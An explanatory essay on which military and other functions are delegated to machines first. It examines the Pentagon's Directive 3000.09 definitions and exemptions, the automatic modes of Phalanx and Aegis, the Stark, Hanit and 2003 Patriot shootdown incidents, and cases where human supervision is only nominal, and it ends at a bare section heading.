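# Which functions are handed to machines first, and why

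## What full autonomy means and where it already exists

Delegating a function to a machine means letting it act without a person approving each action. The practice is much older than today's artificial intelligence. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can find, track and shoot down an incoming missile by themselves. Aircraft jam hostile radars automatically, missile batteries can launch interceptors without an order, and computers trade shares faster than a person can read a price. Yet many offices require an employee to sign for a refund before it is paid.

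Neither safety nor technical ease explains this order. A wrongly paid refund costs a little money, which the firm can usually ask for back, while a naval gun that fires at the wrong thing can kill. A program that checks a receipt against a sales record is also far simpler than one that steers a gun onto a missile. Other features of these functions must have made people willing to give up control of them. People use the word "autonomous" for several quite different arrangements, so it helps to distinguish these before looking for those features.

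### The test: who selects the target

There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The best-known definitions come from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". The 2012 wording, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, ended with "a human operator". The change makes little difference, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

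To select is to identify a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. To engage is to carry the attack out. Three arrangements follow from who does what:

- In a **semi-autonomous** system a person selects and the machine engages. The machine may still do a great deal: track objects, point out likely targets, rank the ones a person has chosen, pick the moment to fire and steer the missile home.
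- In an **operator-supervised** system the machine both selects and engages, while a person watches and can stop it.
- In a **fully autonomous** system the machine selects and engages once someone has switched it on, and no further human decision comes into it.

Academic writers more often speak of a loop of decisions. A human "in the loop" has to act before the machine can attack, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous case. A human "on the loop" supervises the machine and can stop it, and a human "out of the loop" has no part after activation. In the refund example, a program that fills in the form and waits for a clerk's signature is semi-autonomous. If it pays at once while a clerk watches and can cancel the payments, it is operator-supervised, and if nobody watches, it is fully autonomous.

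The US directive's terminology can mislead because it counts operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. A system can therefore be called "autonomous" while a trained crew sits at its console. Much public argument about "fully autonomous" weapons is about such systems.

The lower boundary is unclear too. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has picked, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks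 that supposedly belonged to the formation, the directive doesn't settle whether a person has still selected the target, and therefore whether the weapon counts as semi-autonomous.

### Ability and delegated authority

A machine's ability to do a task alone is separate from its delegated authority, which is permission from its owners to act without asking them.

The Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American defence company Anduril, show the gap between what a weapon can do and how it is used. According to Just Security, they can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and run a whole mission without help. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised. But in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which would make them semi-autonomous in use. The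 evidence for this is the manufacturer's word, and an army in a hard fight might set the drones up differently.

Early versions of the Switchblade 600 are a weaker example of the same point. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target. It could pursue a target by itself after losing its radio link, but operators still flew it for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive. Even the unused ability to pursue a target alone was semi-autonomous, because a person had already selected the target.

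The directive's wording reflects the distinction, perhaps by accident. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon can do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do. A drone like the Altius, if the reports are right, fits both definitions. In setting out which weapons need special approval, the Department of Defense goes by intention and counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its users don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. The rule therefore regulates how people are permitted to use a weapon more than how it is built. Field commanders also need fresh approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its category. Without that requirement, a change of settings could turn one kind of weapon into the other.

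Permission can come from several parties, and any of them may refuse. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI systems, the most capable current models, are "simply not reliable enough" for the purpose, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* recounts. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. Amodei's reason also shows that permission depends partly on ability, since a system may be able to complete an attack but do so too unreliably for anyone to want to allow it.

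### The main cases

The table lists the four functions people most often cite as proof that machines already act alone, and two weapons that come closer to full autonomy in the strict sense.

| Function | Example and date | What the machine does once switched on | Does a person supervise? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship defence | Phalanx gun, US Navy, from 1980 | Finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles and aircraft | Yes. The crew turns on the automatic mode and can make the gun hold fire | Operator-supervised |
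| Missile defence | Patriot, US Army, from the 1980s | In automatic mode, classifies incoming objects and launches interceptors | Yes. A crew at a console can stop an engagement | Operator-supervised in automatic mode |
| Self-protection jamming | Deception jammers on US combat aircraft, from the 1960s | Detects a hostile radar and sends signals that mislead it | Loosely. The aircrew can switch the set off but does not approve each response | Operator-supervised at most |
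| Share trading | Programme trading on US exchanges, from the 1980s; high-frequency trading, from the 2000s | Places and cancels orders under preset rules | Yes, over the program as a whole. Staff can halt it but do not approve single orders | Operator-supervised |
| Attack on radars | Harpy drone, Israel, from the early 1990s | Searches for radars that are transmitting and dives onto them | Nobody selects the individual radar | Arguably fully autonomous |
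| Attack on ground targets | V2U drone, Russia, February 2025 | Reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets using AI | Reportedly not | Fully autonomous, if the reports are right |

In most of the famous examples of "full autonomy", an operator supervises the machine. The ship's gun, the missile battery and the trading program all select and act by themselves, but someone is assigned to watch each one and can stop it. The jammer is the closest of the four to full autonomy, because a pilot under attack has to attend to other things.

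The Department of Defense counts a weapon as operator-supervised only if its design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Read strictly, this excludes a weapon with a stop button that nobody could press in time. Supervision is nominal when the person formally in charge lacks the time or information to change the outcome, as critics have said of the Patriot. A "yes" in the table therefore means that supervision formally exists, but operators may have less control than that suggests.

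Evidence for the last two rows is thinner. The Harpy's ability to find and destroy radars on its own is well established, but Just Security calls it only "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The account of the V2U comes from the intelligence service of Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, the drone's owner. An earlier claim of full autonomy is also disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya with no data link to an operator, and some analysts took this as the first use of a fully autonomous weapon against people. The manufacturer, STM, says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. The lack of a data link does not settle the dispute, because a semi-autonomous drone can also finish its attack after losing its link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June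 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and onboard software could keep each drone on course if the signal dropped.

### Directive 3000.09 as an order of delegation

The Pentagon is one of the few institutions that have written down which functions they will hand to machines more readily than others, though its officials did not present the text as a ranking. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires most of them to pass a senior review twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Three of the department's highest officials must approve each time, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon, and the conditions for exemption are a fair guide to what the department finds easy to delegate.

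| Exemption | The person's part | Force allowed | Targets allowed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Semi-autonomous weapons | Selects the targets | Any, including lethal | Any | Any |
| 2. Defence of people | Watches and can stop the weapon | Any, including lethal | Materiel only | Local defence of crewed platforms, or of installations with personnel, against time-critical or saturation attacks |
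| 3. Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Watches and can stop the weapon | Any, including lethal | Materiel only | Protecting remotely piloted or autonomous craft on operations |
| 4. Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons | None required | Non-lethal and non-kinetic only | Materiel only | Any |

Materiel means equipment, such as a missile or a radar, as opposed to a person. A saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than people can handle one by one. Non-kinetic force works by something other than physical impact. For example, electronic attack uses radio energy to jam or deceive an opponent's sensors or communications.

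The first exemption allows lethal force against people because a person has selected the target. Under the second, the machine selects the target, but it may attack only equipment, only in defence, and only with an operator watching. The ship's gun and the missile battery fit this exemption closely, and the drafters very likely had them in mind. Only the fourth exemption allows a machine to operate without a supervisor, and it requires that the force be non-lethal and non-kinetic and that the target be equipment. A device that stunned or dazzled people by itself would not qualify, because its targets are people, nor would one that rammed an empty drone, because ramming is kinetic force.

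Speed cannot be the whole reason for these exemptions, because the third does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. A supervised weapon that protects a robot boat is exempt from the review even if the threat comes slowly. The phrase "materiel only" also does not guarantee that nobody dies. The Department of Defense refers readers to its general military dictionary for the meaning of "materiel", which covers military equipment broadly, and an aircraft is equipment whether or not a pilot sits in it.

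Weapons exempt from senior review still need realistic testing and a legal review, and their design must still let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that this phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. The directive bans no weapons. Senior officials can approve a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and in cases of urgent military need the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review. Congress has since passed a provision on the notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, and of no official statement that it had not.

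The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed platforms such as a drone that only takes pictures. Unlike exempt systems, these excluded systems need not meet any of the directive's requirements for testing or human judgment, although other rules may apply to them. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that cyber systems were excluded because several other policies already governed them and the department saw no need to add a requirement. The directive gives no reason for excluding mines. A mine explodes without anyone deciding that it should, so on a plain reading of "select and engage" it looks at least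 as autonomous as a ship's gun.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The exemptions may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a general order on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

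The order does not prescribe new exemptions, and its aims are in tension. Agencies are to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests that fewer weapons would need review, but they must also keep AI systems controllable and hold commanders accountable at every level. The order also addresses who may withhold permission, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This requirement came only months after the quarrel with Anthropic, in which the Pentagon took actions against the company that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as unprecedented and coercive.

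As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive could be found. The Pentagon may have one that it has not made public, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex of its own. Until a new text is published, the four exemptions of 2023 are the latest the public can examine. Meanwhile, plans to use such weapons are moving ahead. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department plans to have a new four-star command for uncrewed weapons in initial operation by 1 October 2027.

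Critics want the update to address a gap in the definitions. The directive applies to weapons, but AI is increasingly used at an earlier stage, to sift intelligence and propose what to strike. CSIS argues that the whole chain from detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system. Under the directive's "select and engage" test, if software draws up a list of targets and an officer approves each one in seconds, a person has selected the target. The weapon then used is classed as semi-autonomous, however little the officer knew.

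### Four candidate drivers

A driver, in what follows, is a feature of a function that makes people more willing to delegate it. There are four candidates:

- **Speed:** people hand over a function when the action has to come faster than a person can judge and respond.
- **Perceived non-lethality:** people hand over a function more easily when they believe that the action itself cannot kill anyone.
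- **Reversibility:** people tolerate a machine's mistakes when someone can undo them or make them good, soon enough and fully enough.
- **Accountability gaps:** people let a machine act more freely when nobody can be, or in practice is, made to answer for its errors.

The directive reflects the first two in the words "time-critical" and "non-lethal, non-kinetic". Its exemptions contain nothing about undoing a mistake. Officially, there is no accountability gap, because the directive holds the people who authorise or operate a weapon to the law of war, however autonomous the weapon is.

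## Speed and the close-in defence of ships

The usual explanation for why navies let guns choose their own targets is that people are too slow. The Pentagon's exemption for defence against "time-critical" attacks rests on the same idea. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The threat arrives faster than a person can decide what to do about it.
2. Failing to act costs more than a false action, meaning an action taken against something that was not a real threat or proper target.
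3. The machine can tell a threat from a non-threat well enough.
4. So the machine should act without waiting for a person.

This argument probably best fits guns that shoot down missiles just before they reach a ship. Navies have used these guns long enough to have had some accidents with them.

### What the Phalanx gun does

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with six barrels, its own radars and its own computer. It is a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past everything else. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, writes that such weapons exist to give "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the gun, no other close-in weapon in service carries out the whole sequence by itself. The steps are these:

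1. Search. A radar sweeps the area around the ship for moving objects.
2. Track. A second radar follows a contact and measures its range, speed and course while the mount swings towards it.
3. Evaluate. The computer compares these measurements with preset limits, such as how fast the contact is moving and whether it is heading for the ship.
4. Fire. The gun shoots at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim.
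5. Assess the kill. The computer checks whether the target is still coming, then goes on firing or looks for the next one.

Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, reports that the gun takes about three seconds to react to a new target and opens fire at about 2,000 yards (1.8 kilometres). The current magazine holds only 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire, and the older one held enough for perhaps five targets. A burst at the wrong object therefore leaves less ammunition for a real missile, even if it hurts nobody.

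None of the five steps needs a person. But the evaluation depends on how an object moves, and a friendly aircraft that flies low and fast towards the ship can look much like a missile.

### How many seconds a crew has

Radar waves travel almost in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. The missile comes into view at about 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. For an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 28 kilometres.

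| | Missile at 300 m/s, just under the speed of sound | Missile at 900 m/s, nearly three times the speed of sound |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| From the horizon to the last moment for ordering the gun into action | 83 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Over the last 1.5 km | 5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

The middle row assumes that the gun needs its three seconds to react and should be firing when the missile is 1.8 kilometres away.

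Raising the antenna to 30 metres adds only about 4 kilometres to the detection range, or 14 seconds of warning against the slower missile. The missile's own height matters far more. If that missile flew at 1,000 metres, it would come into view roughly 150 kilometres out, more than eight minutes before impact. This is why missiles that skim the waves appeal to attackers.

Whether a person can respond in time depends on how far away the missile is when they start. Nobody can study a radar track, reach a judgment and give an order while a missile covers the last 1.5 kilometres. But a crew that spots a single slow missile at the horizon has nearly a minute and a half, which is enough for a prepared officer to look at the track and approve the shot in advance. Against the fast missile, the same officer has less than half a minute, which is tight but might be enough.

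Several missiles at once are much harder to defend against. If an officer needs fifteen seconds for each, 83 seconds is enough for five slow missiles and 26 seconds for one fast one. These are best cases, since they assume that the radar detects a small object just above the waves at the first possible moment.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015) make a stronger claim in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defences that select and engage targets under human supervision, and wrote that the short reaction times required make it physically impossible for people to approve each engagement and still defend effectively. The arithmetic supports this for salvos and for the last kilometre or two of a missile's flight. The support is even clearer for the devices on their list that protect vehicles by intercepting incoming rockets,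 since a rocket fired from 300 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in one second. But "physically impossible" is too strong for a lone subsonic missile that the crew sees early.

### Aegis and who switches the automatic modes on

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's destroyers and cruisers, and several allied navies use it too. It connects a powerful radar, computers and missiles, and can engage targets far beyond the range of a gun. The Navy designed Phalanx to work independently and later connected it to Aegis, so on many ships the gun is now the inner layer of a larger defence.

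In its automatic modes, Aegis follows rules that people have written beforehand, which the Navy calls "doctrine". A rule might have the system engage anything that approaches the ship above a certain speed and below a certain height. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals of naval combat systems, describes people entering doctrine by hand to select how the system will react to threats. The crew assigns weapons to targets and fires them unless such a rule is in force, in which case the system engages whatever meets the conditions while the crew watches and can stop it.

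Responsibility for these settings runs down from the captain. Two US Navy training slides from the Federation of American Scientists cover this. *Weapon Posture 1* puts automatic tracking and automatic engagement "at command discretion", and its notes add that a ship in this posture still cannot fire until operators take further steps. Under *Battle Orders*, captains are to set out in writing which modes their equipment should be in and how much freedom they mean to give the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons during a watch. Both slides cover Navy ships in general, but an Aegis ship has the same chain of command.

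An automatic mode therefore moves the human decision earlier rather than removing it. The captain or an officer decides in advance to let the machine engage a whole class of objects for the next hour or night. They generally have plenty of time to make that choice, so lack of time is usually no excuse for a bad one.

### Two ships with their automatic defences off

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) later released, found that the ship's Phalanx gun was on stand-by throughout the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. But the investigators, who had sworn testimony and radio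 recordings, found that nobody had even switched it to manual. Brindel also said the crew normally left automatic mode off because the gun might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

According to the investigators' timeline, the technician who operated the gun left for the toilet at about 2050. At about 2105 the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information centre noticed. The fighter launched the first missile at about 2107. An officer telephoned the captain's cabin and got no answer, then went to the weapons console and had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the seat. A sailor sent two radio warnings to the fighter. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but the message never reached the tactical action officer. The missile hit at about 2109.

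Two minutes would have been enough for a prepared person to decide to fire. The crew used that time to notice the danger, find people and pass messages. The delay is still an argument for automatic mode, since a gun already switched on would not have needed the absent technician.

It might not have saved the ship, though. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Stark never turned to give the gun a clear shot. A badly connected wire had sometimes made the gun fail one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it in practice for eight weeks.

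The Israeli corvette Hanit had even more defences, with 64 Barak anti-missile missiles as well as a Phalanx, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006). On 14 July 2006, about ten miles off Lebanon, a missile fired by the armed group Hezbollah struck the ship and killed four sailors. At 300 metres a second, the missile would have covered the distance from the shore in about a minute.

Greenberg's *Inquiry*, written for the Israeli news site Ynet, reported that a first inquiry found the navy had left the automatic interception system off because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby and it knew of no missile threat. Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* reported the full military report's finding that an officer had switched off some of the ship's defences about an hour before the attack without telling the commander. The head of the navy thought the missile would have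 hit even with the systems running, but his view deserves some caution because his own service had dismissed the threat as imaginary.

Both crews had reason to worry about shooting down the wrong aircraft, and neither expected a missile. So the premise that failing to act is worse than acting wrongly holds only sometimes, depending on how likely an attack is and what other aircraft are nearby.

How certain a ship should be before firing depends on how many people each possible mistake would kill. Let p be the probability that a contact is a real threat, M the number of deaths if the ship ignores a real one, and F the number of deaths if it fires at a harmless one. Firing leads to fewer deaths on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or when p is greater than F/(F + M). Suppose that a missile would kill 37 people, as on the Stark, and that a harmless contact would be a military aircraft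 with a crew of two. Firing is then the better choice once the chance of a real threat passes 2/39, or about 5 per cent. If the harmless contact would be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold is 200/237, or about 84 per cent.

The calculation counts only lives and assumes that the gun always hits what it fires at. Still, it explains why the same captain could reasonably want automatic mode on in the open ocean and off under a busy air route.

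### When the gun fired

In the Red Sea on 30 January 2024, a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, came within a nautical mile of the American destroyer Gravely before Phalanx shot it down. A senior defence official confirmed this in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or just over 300 metres a second, which means the ship was five or six seconds from being hit.

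According to officials in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. The official who spoke to Military Times would not explain why the longer-range weapons had not stopped this one. The reports show that the gun can destroy a missile with seconds left, but not whether it was in automatic mode, so a person may have approved the shot.

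The clearest case of a gun firing at the wrong target in automatic mode happened on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The American battleship Missouri had fired chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar-guided missiles. The frigate Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a burst at the chaff. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, about four rounds hit the Missouri and one went through a bulkhead, but nobody was hurt.

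Accounts differ on when and why the gun fired. The Defense Department places the burst during an attack by a real Iraqi missile and attributes it to a malfunction. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace for Incoming Missiles in Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, after another ship mistook smoke from an oil fire for a missile launch. If that is right, a human false alarm led to the gun firing by mistake.

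On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder with its Phalanx gun. The plane was towing a practice target on a cable at least two miles long. Both aviators ejected, and the Yugiri's crew rescued them. *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996) reports that Japanese officials suspected a mechanical fault and said the gun's programming should have prevented it from shooting at the plane.

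Four months later, the Japanese investigation concluded that the gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before anyone had confirmed the plane's position, and that the captain failed to catch the mistake, according to the Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The Yugiri incident is weak evidence about how well a machine chooses targets by itself, because a person released the gun too early.

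We don't know how often the machine mistakes something harmless for a threat, because a few incidents do not give an error rate without a count of the hours that navies keep these guns in automatic mode. Nobody died in either incident, and on the open sea few harmless things approach a ship at the height and speed of a missile. Supervision is only a partial safeguard. At 4,500 rounds a minute, a gun fires 150 rounds in two seconds, and Scharre and Horowitz concede that an operator may be too late to prevent a first wrong engagement and may only be able to stop the next.

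### Three ways a person can be unavailable

Lack of time cannot fully explain why people are taken out of a decision, since governments have left the hurried decision to launch nuclear weapons to people. The ship's gun is one example of a broader condition in which nobody can make a decision when it is needed, because there is too little time, there are too many threats, or the radio link to the machine has failed.

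*Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* is a briefing by CNA, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US military. CNA expects human control to become infeasible against threats that are too numerous, too fast or too changeable, and its main example is a large swarm of drones. It expects the same in places that are too dangerous for crews and where an enemy is jamming communications.

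Too many threats can defeat a crew even if each one is slow. CSIS reports that in October 2025 Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles. That is around 170 drones a day. The drones are propeller-driven and far slower than an anti-ship missile, so a person would have time to judge any one of them, but not dozens arriving together.

The attacker can also run short of people. A typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors and a commander who decides on the attack. An army that wants to fly many more drones must either train more crews or let software do some of the crews' work.

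CNA also cautions that autonomous weapons are most useful in the same conditions where people are least able to notice that a weapon has gone wrong and stop it. It therefore recommends that before using such weapons the military work out how to ensure they behave as intended, or how to limit the harm if they do not.

### Drones that lose their link

The war in Ukraine has made lost radio links an everyday problem. Most drones there need a continuous connection to a pilot, which jamming, hills or distance can break. According to CSIS, most drones that lose the connection fall out of the sky or drift off course. Jamming is often worst near the target, so a pilot may steer a drone for many kilometres and lose it just before it arrives.

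A limited remedy for a lost signal is terminal guidance, the kind of software that could keep the Operation Spiderweb drones on course. The pilot still picks the target, so the drone remains semi-autonomous. As of 2026, CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. Some drones instead trail a thin optical fibre, which no jammer can block, so a broken radio link does not always force an army to delegate more to machines.

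Russia's V2U goes further, because its software reportedly also finds the target. CSIS is inconsistent about how autonomous the drone is. It states in one passage that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The first claim is more cautious and fits better with how little anyone outside Russia can verify. At most, the V2U shows that an army under heavy jamming is moving toward greater autonomy.

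Speed does little to explain why these drones select their own targets. A parked truck or a gun position may stay in place for hours, so a person would have ample time to select it if the signal got through.

Doing nothing also has different consequences. If a ship's gun does not fire, sailors may die within seconds, whereas if a drone with no link abandons its attack, the army usually loses a cheap aircraft and a chance to hit something. Those losses can matter a great deal over a long war. But avoiding a missed attack is a weaker reason to let a machine choose a target than stopping a missile from hitting a ship.

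### Where CNA would begin

CNA recommends a "crawl-walk-run" approach, in which the United States starts with two uses, the local defence of ships and operations underwater, and applies what it learns there to harder settings. Speed makes autonomy useful to a ship under attack, but CNA gives other reasons for starting there.

CNA's main reason is that few bystanders are at risk. A ship defending itself against missiles and torpedoes at sea is usually far from civilians, and there is little traffic below the surface. CNA's other reason is precedent. Aegis and Phalanx already defend ships automatically under supervision, and submarines and underwater drones already work for long periods without contacting commanders, because communication through water is so limited. Underwater drones act without a person much more because they lose contact than because decisions must be fast. A drone that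 patrols for weeks may have hours to make a decision but no way to reach a commander.

Starting with local defence, as CNA advises, is low-risk in the open ocean, but leaving the same gun switched on in the same mode is much riskier in the Persian Gulf or off a coast at war. The Stark and the Hanit were both at sea and defending only themselves, which is the use CNA has in mind, but aircraft that their crews did not want to shoot down were flying nearby.

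## Missile defence and supervision in name only

Naval crews have left automatic defences off for fear of hitting friendly aircraft, and some of their ships were then hit by missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army took the opposite risk by running its Patriot missile batteries largely on automatic, with many friendly aircraft overhead, and relying on the crews at the consoles to catch mistakes. Within two weeks, Patriots had shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew.

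### How supervision becomes nominal

Supervision can be nominal even with a soldier at the console and a stop button that works, if the soldier has too little time or information to use it well. A Patriot engagement goes roughly like this:

1. The radar finds an object. The computer compares its flight path with stored profiles and sends a coded radio query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
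2. The computer labels the object, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The operator sees a symbol.
3. In semi-automatic mode, the battery holds fire until the operator authorises a launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it.
4. The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

In automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it, while in semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator approves. An operator in automatic mode therefore has to find a reason to object, often within seconds. But most of what the operator knows about the object comes from the same computer that has just labelled it. To doubt a wrong label, the operator needs another source of information, such as a radio link to someone with a wider view or long experience of the system's errors. Without that, semi-automatic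 mode helps little, because the operator will approve action based on the label.

*Patriot Wars* (2017) is an insider's history of the problem by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war people would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and returning bombers. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

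In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they had too little time to work through each step by hand. The Army came home convinced that the system worked. But in 1992, General Accounting Office investigators found strong evidence for only about nine per cent of the reported interceptions, according to Boese in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The Army nevertheless cut its crews' training and staffed the consoles with less experienced soldiers.

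Staying alert is hard for anyone in this job. After the 2003 losses, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He thinks an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official category.

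### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado, at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. It was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. Its crew fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

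The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about, probably a loss of power. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the soldiers had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace. The summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was cut off from headquarters. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile also covered types from all over the world, which made it broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

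Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry says about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew hurried partly because the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

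Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot got a correct warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft, but the warning didn't show whose radar it was. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

By then commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. This let the computers stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. With no missile there to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18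 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

Under the standby rule, which was supposed to put a person back in charge, the order to ready the launchers had become the decision to fire. The person giving it seems not to have realised this. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought that unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

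The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against Iraqi missiles. It also identified three weaknesses behind the losses. The encrypted IFF performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. The different air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's displays, software and operating rules suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. The board wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require changes to the displays, software, operating rules and training.

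Hawley's investigation found earlier causes of the losses. Tests had shown for years that Patriot sometimes misidentified objects, but the crews' training did not usefully reflect these warnings. Boese reports that the system had wrongly targeted friendly aircraft in exercises in 2000 and 2002. Crews practised set routines until they could do them without thinking, which prepared them poorly to notice when a routine didn't fit. The Army's inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

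### One error in 20,000 flights, or one in six shots

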